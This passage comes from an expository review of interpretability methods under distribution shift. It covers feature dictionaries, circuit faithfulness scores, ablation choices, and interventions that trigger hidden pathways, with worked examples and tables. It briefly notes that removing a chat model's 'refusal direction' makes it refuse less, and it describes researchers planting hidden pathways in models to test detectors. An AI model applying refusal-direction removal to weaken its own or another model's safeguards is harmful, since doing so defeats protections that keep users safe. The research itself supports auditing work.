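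The other explanation is that a feature may vary little and still matter. If one feature has variance 4 and an independent one has variance 0.01, discarding the second loses only 0.25 per cent of the total variance. A copy without the second feature can work well on P if the first is usually enough there, but fail on inputs where the answer depends on the second. Friedman and colleagues cite evidence that how strongly a network represents a feature depends partly on how common the feature is in training and how hard it is to compute, so a weakly represented feature can still be important.

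The explanations suggest different remedies. If the fitting data cause the failure, refitting the copy on new inputs should restore its faithfulness. If the method favours features with high variance, refitting will help only where the important features vary more on the new inputs. Friedman and colleagues did not run this comparison. Neither explanation covers one-hot attention, a simplification that uses no data and discards no directions.

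### Feature dictionaries

Work on larger models has mostly studied feature dictionaries. A dictionary has an encoder, which turns a layer's activations into a long list of feature values z, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which rebuilds an activation vector from them:

ĥ = Wz + b

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a constant vector. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 768 activations at each layer, a typical dictionary has 24,576 features. To name a feature, researchers look at the texts that activate it most strongly.

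A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its input activations. A transcoder predicts the output of one of the network's feedforward blocks (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) from the block's input, so it can replace the block. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported that, in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and easy for people to interpret as sparse autoencoders.

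Training fits the encoder and decoder to activations from particular texts. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) examine what happens when other texts produce activations in different directions.

A two-dimensional case shows the effect. Suppose two neurons' activations vary independently around zero on P, with variances 4 and 1, and a simplified description can keep only one direction. The best choice is the first neuron's axis. Projecting onto it loses the second neuron's variance, so the average squared error is 1. On Q, the activations form the same cloud turned by 30 degrees. The description still uses the old axis, and now loses

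4 · sin² 30° + 1 · cos² 30° = 1 + 0.75 = 1.75.

Turning the axis by 30 degrees as well would bring the loss back to 1.

In a real layer, Lim and colleagues keep r directions. They take the second-moment matrix M, which an earlier section used to compare linear readouts, and call the r directions with the largest average squared activation the active subspace. The r main directions of the decoder W form the explainer subspace. Let Π_P and Π_Q be the matrices that project onto the active subspaces for P and Q, and Π_W the one for the explainer. The "faithfulness gap" is

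Δ = ‖Π_Q − Π_W‖_F,

the square root of the sum of the squared entries of the difference. It is 0 when the two subspaces coincide and √(2r) when they are at right angles. In the two-dimensional case it is √2 · sin 30°, or 0.71.

Lim and colleagues' first proposition limits how far the active subspace can turn:

‖Π_Q − Π_P‖_F ≤ (2/γ_P) · ‖M_Q − M_P‖_F

γ_P is the gap between the r-th and (r+1)-th largest eigenvalues of M_P, the matrix M on P. In the example the eigenvalues are 4 and 1, so γ_P is 3. The matrices differ by 2.12, and the limit is 1.41, which is twice the actual value.

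Their second proposition relates the gap to the projection loss L, the average squared length of what a projection discards on Q. If λ₁ and λ_d are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M_Q, and γ_Q is the gap after its r-th eigenvalue, then

(γ_Q/2) · Δ² ≤ L(Π_W) − L(Π_Q) ≤ ((λ₁ − λ_d)/2) · Δ².

The proof adds up what the explainer misses in each of the r active directions and subtracts what it captures in the others. The missed and captured shares each add up to Δ²/2. Replacing one unit of an active direction with one unit of an inactive direction increases the loss by at least γ_Q and at most λ₁ − λ_d. These two values are equal in two dimensions, so the lower and upper limits on the extra loss are both 0.75, which matches the value calculated above.

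With more dimensions, the limits can be far apart, and a large gap may add little to the loss. If the variances were 4 and 3.9, a quarter turn would produce the largest possible gap but raise the loss only from 3.9 to 4.

A more basic limitation is that "active" refers to the size of the activations, and the largest activations may not be the ones the network uses. If the later layers in the example use only the second neuron, the first neuron's axis still minimizes projection loss on P but retains nothing that affects the output. This is the simplest case of Friedman and colleagues' second explanation, and a faithfulness gap of zero does not rule it out.

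### How far do the directions turn?

Lim and colleagues trained dictionaries for the language models GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B on general text. They measured the gap with r = 64, for which the largest possible gap is 11.31, on three other sources: web text from after each model's training, financial filings, and HaluEval, a set of prompts designed to make models state falsehoods.

| Gap between dictionary and active subspace | Familiar text | Later web text | Financial filings | HaluEval |
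|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, transcoder | 5.89 | 6.17 | 9.79 | 9.97 |
| Pythia, transcoder | 7.73 | 8.72 | 10.75 | 10.46 |
| GPT-2, sparse autoencoder | 9.76 | 9.75 | 10.98 | 10.95 |
| Pythia, sparse autoencoder | 9.95 | 10.20 | 11.10 | 11.03 |

For the transcoders, the gap grew slightly on later web text and much more on the other two sources. The GPT-2 transcoder's subspace overlapped the active subspace by 73 per cent on familiar text and 22 per cent on HaluEval. The sparse autoencoders' overlap was already low on familiar text, at 26 per cent for GPT-2 and 23 per cent for Pythia, so it had less room to fall on new inputs. The explanation that a dictionary aligns well with familiar text but poorly with new inputs therefore fits transcoders better than sparse autoencoders.

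### Realigning a dictionary

The Geometry-Adaptive Explainer adjusts the decoder to new inputs in three steps. It needs activations from the new source but no labels.

1. Estimate the active subspace from about 2,000 prompts.
2. Rotate the decoder's main directions onto that subspace, choosing the rotation that moves the dictionary least. The decoder's remaining directions are lost.
3. Refit the decoder so that it rebuilds the new activations from the existing feature values, with penalties for leaving the new subspace and for moving away from the rotated dictionary.

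The encoder stays fixed, so a given text activates the same features at the same strength. With the settings already chosen, the adjustment took 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia. Training a new dictionary took about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia.

Lim and colleagues report several scores, and the table gives two of them, replacement loss and comprehensiveness, for the transcoders before and after realignment. Replacement loss is the change in the network's prediction error when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations, so it should be close to zero. To calculate comprehensiveness, they remove the 32 most important features from the reconstruction and measure how far the target word's score falls, relative to the effect of removing all the features. A higher value means that the top features account for more of the effect. The value can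 exceed 1 because the remaining features may lower the target word's score.

| New text | GPT-2, replacement loss | GPT-2, comprehensiveness | Pythia, replacement loss | Pythia, comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later web text | 0.0281 → 0.0167 | 1.017 → 1.494 | 0.0278 → 0.0269 | 1.091 → 1.354 |
| Financial filings | 0.0201 → 0.0009 | 1.025 → 1.618 | 0.0300 → 0.0230 | 0.828 → 1.652 |
| HaluEval | 0.0473 → 0.0014 | 0.737 → 0.963 | 0.0354 → 0.0276 | 1.021 → 1.693 |

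In both models, realignment reduced the replacement loss proportionally less on later web text, where the gap had grown least, than on the other two sources. It matched or beat retraining and other adaptation methods on most scores. The improvements on HaluEval were much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model tested, where the replacement loss fell from 0.0652 to 0.0602 and comprehensiveness rose from 0.789 to 0.794. Lim and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons.

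The results are weaker evidence that the shift had damaged the explanations. On unseen text from the familiar source, the original transcoders scored 1.011 for GPT-2 and 0.746 for Pythia on comprehensiveness. Only one of the six scores on new text, GPT-2's on HaluEval, is lower than the same model's score on the familiar source. Scores from different texts are not strictly comparable, but the gaps widened much more consistently than comprehensiveness fell. Realignment also raised comprehensiveness on the familiar source, to 1.109 and 0.820. Lim and colleagues attribute this to small differences between any sample and the full training data. Another possible reason is that they chose the method's settings by checking replacement loss and comprehensiveness on separate prompts from each source, which would favour good scores with or without a shift.

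Comprehensiveness also has a limited connection to faithfulness as defined above, because it starts from the dictionary's reconstruction and measures how much of its effect comes from a few features. Replacement loss is the more direct test because it compares the reconstruction with the original network.

An experiment with the GPT-2 transcoder on HaluEval, using r = 32, separates the effects of the rotation and the refit. Rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but comprehensiveness fell from 0.74 to 0.44. The refit alone left a gap of 5.88 and raised comprehensiveness to 0.85. Both steps together left a gap of 1.59 and gave the best scores. For the sparse autoencoders, by contrast, Lim and colleagues selected rotation alone in four of six settings. New data clearly help, as Friedman and colleagues' first explanation would predict, but aligning the dictionary with the most active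 directions is not enough to make it faithful.

### Does a feature keep its meaning?

Lim and colleagues caution that a feature's meaning may change after realignment even if its activations stay the same. A feature's effect on the output depends on its column in the decoder, and realignment changes the columns. If "feature 17 is active on this text" is true of the original dictionary, it is also true of the realigned one, but "feature 17 makes the model more likely to name a nationality" may be true of only one of them.

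In one example, GPT-2 had to complete a prompt with "American". Lim and colleagues took the three features with the largest effect in the realigned dictionary and calculated how much they favoured words for nationalities over unrelated words. Each feature was active at the same strength with both decoders, but the total was −0.55 with the original decoder, which favoured the unrelated words, and +1.39 with the realigned one, which favoured nationalities.

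A fairer test used three features for each concept, chosen in advance with only the original dictionary and familiar text. For nationalities, first names and professions, the direct effect of these features kept the same sign in 93 to 96 per cent of cases on new prompts, and the correlation between the old and new effects was 0.86 to 0.93. The features mostly kept their meaning in this test. But an auditor who has named features on P would still need to recheck the names after realignment, much as a retrained probe needs a new test of what it measures.

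### Names that depend on the dataset

A name that fits on one set of inputs can also fail on another, even when the network and the dictionary stay the same. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for individual neurons in the language model BERT in their paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They looked at the sentences from three sources that activated neuron 221 most strongly. Those from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

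Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four datasets. When people examined the ten sentences with the highest activations, they agreed that there was a pattern for 80 per cent of neurons, but also for 82 per cent of random directions in activation space. They agreed that there was a pattern in 14 per cent of sets of ten randomly chosen sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two properties of BERT's activation space. Different datasets occupy separate regions of the space, so the top sentences for a given direction come from a different region in each dataset. Similar sentences also lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. A pattern among them may therefore reflect the region where that dataset's most extreme sentences lie. The annotators were also quick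 to see patterns, which added to the effect.

Some directions did have a stable meaning. For each pair of a neuron and a common word, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by the neuron's activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.6 per cent showed the same trend in all four datasets, but that is still far more than the roughly 0.06 per cent expected if the datasets' patterns were unrelated. Checking a direction's name on several datasets can separate the stable directions from the others, although four datasets do not cover every possible text.

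Feature dictionaries, which researchers developed partly to find more meaningful units than neurons, also depend on their training data. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary study, compared two sparse autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One was trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly general text, and the other on conversations with chatbots. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on 400 million tokens.

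The chat-trained dictionary explained 81 per cent of the variance in the activations on conversations and 74 per cent on the Pile. The other dictionary explained 75 per cent on conversations and 81 per cent on the Pile. By these averages, both explain slightly less of the variance on unfamiliar text.

The difference was much larger for refusal, a concept that matters for safety. The researchers calculated the model's "refusal direction", the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. Removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less often. A single feature of the chat-trained dictionary approximated this direction better than 32 features of the Pile-trained one. The researchers think harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the dictionary to learn a feature for them, whereas general mentions of harm are common. An auditor who looked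 for a refusal feature in the Pile-trained dictionary might wrongly conclude that the model has no concept of refusal.

The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on activations from the base model (the version before chat training) processing conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on activations from the chat model processing the Pile.

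However, the study trained only one dictionary for each combination, and two dictionaries can differ by chance alone. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compared dictionaries trained on the same model and data from different random starting weights. For a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. "The dictionary contains this feature" is therefore often not an invariant statement, even on P. Measuring the effect of the data properly would require training several dictionaries on each dataset and comparing the differences between datasets with those within them. The observed contrast for the refusal direction is large, and the frequency of harmful requests is a plausible reason for it, but its true size remains uncertain.

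Dictionary features also don't reliably transfer better than ordinary probes. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether a question is answerable. Probes on the raw activations did better than dictionary features within a domain, and the features transferred inconsistently to other domains. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) added probes based on dictionary features to a set of ordinary methods, to test whether features close to the network's own concepts help when labelled examples are few or faulty. On average, adding them brought no improvement with as few as two training examples, with very unequal classes or with up to half of the labels wrong.

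### The right outputs from a different computation

A sparse approximation of part of a network, such as a transcoder, may reproduce that part's activations accurately but compute them by a different mechanism, just as different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. Olah (2025) calls this problem mechanistic unfaithfulness in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note from Anthropic's interpretability research.

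A simplified copy of a model can match the original on every tested input and still differ on new ones. Suppose part of a network receives two numbers, x and y, each either 0 or 1, and should output 1 only if both are 1. It could take the smaller number, multiply the two, or compute ReLU(x + y − 1). All three methods give the same answer on the four possible inputs, but if x and y are both 0.5, they give 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If a transcoder learned one method from a component that used another, tests on the original four inputs wouldn't reveal the difference. Training wouldn't penalise it either, because training rewards only accurate outputs and few active features.

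A cross-layer transcoder can write its features' effects directly into several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that such transcoders could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps while still matching the model's behaviour. The researchers found this in a toy model of logical functions, where they knew the true computation.

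Suppose that in the original model x switches on y and y switches on z, while in the copy x switches on z directly. The two agree as long as only x can switch on y. If a new kind of input switches on y without x, the original produces z and the copy does not. A researcher can expose the same difference by ablation. Setting y to zero while x is on turns off z in the original but not in the copy.

In an online discussion of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, one reader thought that faithfulness essentially means agreement on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on numbers other than 0 and 1. The person who replied agreed that a faithful copy should behave like the original on other data, but pointed out that two circuits could both multiply arbitrary numbers perfectly and still use different methods. Someone who only wants to predict outputs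 could use either circuit in place of the other, but someone who plans to switch off a step inside the network could not, because the other circuit may not have that step.

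## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain the model on another?

A circuit is also a simplified copy of a network that keeps only the part of the computational graph responsible for a particular behaviour. The graph's nodes are components such as attention heads and feedforward blocks, and its edges carry the output of one component to a later one.

The most studied example is a circuit in GPT-2 Small for a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary". "Interpretability in the Wild" (2023), which reported the circuit, describes it as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

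### How researchers find and score a circuit

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, set out the usual procedure.

1. Choose a set of prompts for the task. Pair each one with a counterfactual prompt that has a different right answer, for example because the names have changed.
2. Score every edge on every prompt. The direct method replaces the activation that the edge carries with the one from the counterfactual prompt and measures how much the output changes. A large model has about a million edges, so faster methods estimate the change from gradients.
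3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the highest averages.
5. Ablate all the other edges by replacing their activations, and compare the output with the full network's on new prompts. If the match is too poor, keep more edges.

The comparison uses the logit difference m, which is the network's score for the right answer minus its score for the counterfactual answer. If G is the full network, C the circuit and ∅ the network with everything ablated, the faithfulness of the circuit is

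f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Suppose m is 3 for the full network and −3 with everything ablated. A circuit with an m of 2.4 has a faithfulness of 5.4/6, or 0.9. Researchers usually aim for at least 0.8.

The score can exceed 1 because some of the discarded edges may have favoured the wrong answer. If removing them raises the difference to 4.2, the faithfulness is 1.2. The score can also fall below 0 when the circuit keeps edges that favour the wrong answer and discards the ones that offset them. A difference of −3.6, for example, gives a faithfulness of −0.1. Since a score of 1 matches the original model, a circuit that scores 1.2 is as far from it as one that scores 0.8. An average of 1 may also come from some prompts that score 0.5 and others that score 1.5.

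Because step 3 averages each edge's scores over the prompts, the circuit depends on how often each kind of prompt appears. An edge that scores 8 on one prompt in a hundred and 0 on the others averages 0.08, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 every time. If the rare kind of prompt makes up half of the deployment distribution Q, the first edge averages 4 on Q, but the circuit does not contain it.

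### Transfer between variants of one task

Rai and colleagues tested how often this matters using four tasks: indirect object identification, addition, sequence completion (continuing a sequence that has already occurred in the prompt) and entity binding, where a prompt states which object is in which box and then asks about one of the boxes. They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or domain. For example, a sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use letters instead of names.

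The researchers tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each only on tasks it performed reasonably well. For each variant of a task, they found a circuit from 600 prompts, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and tested it on 200 prompts from another variant of the same task. They counted a circuit as failing to transfer if it was less faithful than the other variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

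| Pairs of variants | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits transferred in 172 of 272 tests, counting each direction of the 136 pairs separately. Entity binding accounts for 101 of those pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. The totals also don't distinguish small shortfalls from large ones when both exceed the noise.

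Some shortfalls were large. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first entity in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, even though the prompts otherwise had the same form. Circuits transferred less well and shared fewer edges the further apart their positions were. Those for neighbouring positions shared 60 to 76 per cent of their combined edges, while those for the first and eighth positions shared 41 per cent.

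A one-way transfer can mean that one mechanism contains the other or that the two overlap. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but the reverse was not true. The seven pairs that transferred in neither direction are the best evidence that a network can use different mechanisms for what people regard as one task.

An auditor could not have determined which circuits transfer by counting shared edges. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way. It was lower, at 0.45, for pairs that transferred in neither direction.

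### High faithfulness does not show a single mechanism

An auditor might try to avoid these failures by searching for one circuit on a broad mixture of prompts. Rai and colleagues did this for pairs of tasks, mixing prompts from both tasks in equal proportions. The table shows the faithfulness of three circuits in Llama.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
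|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits found for addition and entity binding do not transfer to the other task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two does well on both. The search on the mixture mostly merged the two separate circuits. Of the merged circuit's edges, 28 per cent occur in both separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit and 2 per cent in neither.

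This can happen because each edge's score is averaged over the mixture. An edge that scores 6 on addition and 0 on entity binding averages 3, so it ranks above an edge that scores 1 on every prompt. The circuit therefore includes the most important edges for each task. Faithfulness can't reveal the merger because it only measures whether the circuit's edges are enough to reproduce the model's output. If one set of edges is enough for addition and another for entity binding, the two sets together may well be enough for both.

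The merged circuit also depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt. If only 5 per cent of the prompts were about addition, the addition edge would average 0.3 and might drop out of the circuit. A broad set of prompts can make a circuit faithful on a wider range of inputs, but a researcher who describes that circuit as one algorithm may be describing something the network never carries out.

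Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before averaging. For each prompt, their method lists the edges that account for 99 per cent of the total score, compresses this list to 20 numbers, and uses a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar lists. The ordinary search then finds one circuit for each group.

The method separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also worked fairly well on the seven pairs of variants whose circuits had not transferred in either direction. It put all the indirect object identification prompts, and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity binding prompts, in groups dominated by one variant. Random grouping would give 50 per cent. In four of the seven cases, the groups' circuits were clearly faithful to different variants, and in a fifth the pattern was weaker. Random groups produced such a separation in two cases. On the other 129 pairs,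 the method did not consistently find more structure than random grouping.

The researchers had to specify how many variants each task contained, because the automatic criterion split the prompts too finely. An auditor would not usually know this number. The method also assumes that the edge scores reflect the mechanism, and it does not define how to assign a new prompt to a group. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

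### Circuits that reuse the same parts

Other evidence suggests that networks reuse much of a circuit when the prompts change. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) added "Mary was happy" to the example about the store, so that both names occur twice. The three-step algorithm should then fail, because it discards both names. In another variant, "Mary" occurs three times.

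| Prompts | Logit difference, network | Logit difference, circuit | Circuit divided by network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The last column shows a simpler version of faithfulness that does not subtract the result for the fully ablated network. The circuit kept giving the right answer but matched GPT-2 less and less closely, since GPT-2 gave that answer with much lower confidence.

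Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation, which replaces paths outside the circuit with their average activations. Some attention heads detect repeated names. In the original prompts only "John" occurs twice, so the paths that carry other words to these heads hardly affect the output, and the circuit omits them. In the new prompts "Mary" also occurs twice. The full network detects both repetitions, which weakens its preference for "Mary", but the circuit detects only the repeated "John" and suppresses that name. As with one-hot attention in the previous section, the simplification removes interference and makes the network appear to perform better than it does.

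When the researchers searched for new circuits on the two variants, they found all the original heads again, and most kept their function. The overlap in edges was 92 per cent for one variant and 85 per cent for the other. The model therefore reuses the original heads, but a few missing edges were enough to make the original circuit unfaithful. A network can use the same components for two kinds of prompt and connect them differently, which helps to explain why Rai and colleagues found that none of the seven pairs for this task transferred both ways in GPT-2. Sequence completion is the clearest case of a circuit that keeps working, as all nine pairs transferred both ways.

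Some variation between circuits may be only noise from the choice of prompts. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, separated this noise from the effect of wording. They first compared circuits found on four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from the same source. EAP-IG, a common method for scoring edges, averages gradients at several points between the counterfactual and the real input. Wu and colleagues instead weighted each gradient by how far the edge's activation moves in that step. Their circuits overlapped across the sets at least as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

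They then found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts written from several templates. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Templates also affected the circuits for indirect object identification and a task about years, as well as circuits in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

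Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Their results don't establish this. Many templates could share a few circuits, as the two groups suggest, and the experiment with mixtures shows that one circuit can cover several mechanisms. But an auditor who has tested ten templates can't tell whether the eleventh will use a circuit already found. Training networks with fewer connections did not clearly help. It increased the overlap between circuits for different templates, but also between circuits for different tasks, so the network may have been using the same few components for everything.

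### Average and worst-case agreement

Even within one template, a circuit that matches the network well on average can disagree with it on some prompts. The faithfulness score is a poor tool for finding these prompts because it can be extreme even when the circuit and the network differ little. If the network's logit difference on a prompt exceeds the ablated network's by only 0.01, and the circuit's exceeds the ablated network's by 0.21, the faithfulness is 21, although the circuit and the network differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that most extreme scores on single prompts arise in this way. For one prompt, the distance from a perfect score was 0.267 with 31 edges in the circuit and rose to about 80 as they added more.

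An earlier study, by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, avoided the problem by comparing the full output probabilities. If the network gives the word y probability M(y) and the circuit gives it C(y), the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

D = Σ M(y) · log(M(y)/C(y)), summed over all words y.

The divergence is 0 when the circuit and the network agree exactly. If the network gave one word a probability of 1, a divergence of 5 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent.

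Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso examined three published circuits. For each task, they tested all million combinations of 1,000 prompts with 1,000 other prompts that supplied the replacement activations. For indirect object identification, the mean divergence was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. In the worst prompt, Sean gives someone a basketball. The network correctly predicted "Tiffany", but the circuit's top prediction was "them". Six of the ten worst combinations involved a kiss or a necklace, and the researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the network outside the circuit. The other four involved a basketball, so romantic objects are at most part of the explanation.

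The circuit for the greater-than task did better. In this task, a network given "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" should continue with a number above 94. The circuit's mean divergence from the network was 2.09 and the maximum was 5.31. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top prediction matched the network's.

A maximum over a sample says little about combinations outside it, so the study also gives a bound for percentiles. Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the divergence, with p written as a fraction. Draw n combinations independently, sort their divergences from low to high, and take the one in position k = ⌈(p + ε)n⌉, where ε is a small safety margin and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least k of the samples lie below x_p. Each sample does so with probability p, so

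Pr(the value is at least x_p) = Pr(Binomial(n, p) ≤ k − 1).

For the 95th percentile with ε = 0.01, a sample of 1,282 makes this probability 95 per cent. The auditor can then say, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 5 per cent of combinations have a divergence larger than the 1,231st smallest in the sample. The 99.9th percentile, with 99.9 per cent confidence and ε = 0.0005, requires a sample of 31,236.

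The million combinations were not independent, because every prompt appeared a thousand times. Counting them as 1,000 samples lowers the confidence for the 95th percentile to about 92 per cent. The bound also doesn't restrict the remaining 5 per cent of combinations. If those are 20 times as likely under Q, they could make up all of Q, by the ratio bound from an earlier section. A guarantee for every input in a range needs a proof, as with the certified circuits in a later section.

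### The replacement activations are a second distribution

Each divergence depends on two prompts. The network has to complete one, drawn from the test distribution P, and the other, drawn from a source R, supplies replacement activations for the ablated edges. A circuit that agrees with the network for one choice of R may disagree for another, even if P stays the same.

The original work on the three circuits used a narrower R. For indirect object identification, the replacement sentence kept the original's place and object and changed only the names. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso repeated their test with such matched replacements, the results changed greatly. The table includes the third circuit, which predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation.

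| Task | Any replacement: mean | Any replacement: maximum | Matched replacement: mean | Matched replacement: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

With matched replacements, the greater-than circuit is close to the network throughout the sample. Matching brings the circuit for indirect object identification much closer to the network on average, but that circuit still fails badly on some prompts. In one of these, Jacob and Stephen have fun at a house, and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The network answered "Stephen", but the circuit answered "Jacob", a name that also occurred in the replacement sentence.

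The greater-than result shows how sensitive a circuit's evaluation can be to the choice of prompts. In the worst case with unrestricted replacements, a sentence about a dispute in 1694 received activations from a sentence about a voyage in 1601. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso attribute the high divergence to the years, because few two-digit numbers are above 94 and nearly all are above 01. But the matched replacements also end in 01, and their divergence never exceeded 0.60. The worst-case pair differs from a matched pair only in using "voyage" instead of "dispute", so the noun probably accounts for much of the extra divergence.

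They defend the wider test by arguing that the three-step algorithm for names does not involve places or objects, so a correct circuit should work whichever ones the replacement contains. This test reasonably checks the claim that the circuit is enough by itself. Matched replacements test the weaker claim that the circuit is enough when the rest of the network still carries the right place and object. Nobody replaces activations in deployment, so Q alone does not determine the correct R, which depends on the claim being tested.

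Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, make the same point about ablation more generally. Ablation can replace an activation with zero, with random noise, with its average over a set of prompts, or with its value on another prompt. The last two remove only information that varies across the replacement prompts. Suppose a component outputs 5 on every prompt of a template, and the circuit depends on that 5 but doesn't include the component. The circuit passes if the output is replaced with its average over those prompts, which is still 5, but fails if the output is replaced with zero.

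Researchers must also decide whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and at which words. The seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues compared each combined these choices differently. For example, the circuit for indirect object identification consists of edges, but its discoverers tested it by ablating whole components. Miller and colleagues found that these seemingly minor choices can change faithfulness scores considerably. Researchers who report a score should therefore describe the ablation as well as the test prompts.

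### Interventions that create unnatural activations

Replacement can also create combinations of activations that no real prompt produces. Suppose the activations of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first activation from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that exhaustive replacement of this kind produces points outside the region of natural activations for nearly every shape that region can have. They also measured such departures for three common ways of editing or reconstructing activations.

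Leaving the natural region is harmless for many claims if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. It becomes a problem when it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One of its neurons computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄). The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, so the neuron outputs 0 for all four.

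To turn B into A, a researcher might add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B input becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the silent neuron now outputs 0.5. That output alone changes the network's answer to A, so the intervention works as expected, but through a neuron that plays no part in how the network recognises A inputs.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters to check which interventions relied on them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt. The distance between an edited activation and natural ones did not identify the misleading interventions, which worked through a planted pathway. On a task about "he" and "she", two such distance measures had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading interventions tended to produce activations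 closer to natural ones than the genuine interventions did.

Liu and Chen did better by examining the later layers. They forced each neuron in those layers back into the range of values it takes on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the network's preference disappeared. This measure had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

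The same test found few problems in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8 per cent of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B for directions that change the verb from singular to plural. After Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions, about 30 per cent of the search's successes relied on neurons outside their natural range.

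The low figure for standard interventions rules out only one kind of hidden pathway. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94 per cent of the misleadingly successful interventions that pushed single neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that used unnatural combinations. Liu and Chen also studied interventions meant to change an answer, whereas a circuit test replaces most of the network and is meant to preserve the answer. It is still unknown how often faithfulness scores depend on hidden pathways.

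## Can internal evidence from familiar inputs predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones?

Models that give the same answers on the test distribution P may compute them differently, and those differences may be visible in their activations on P. If so, an auditor could examine a model's activations on familiar inputs and learn something about its behaviour on the deployment distribution Q that can't be learned from its answers on P. The earlier bounds don't rule this out, because they assume only agreement under one particular measure.

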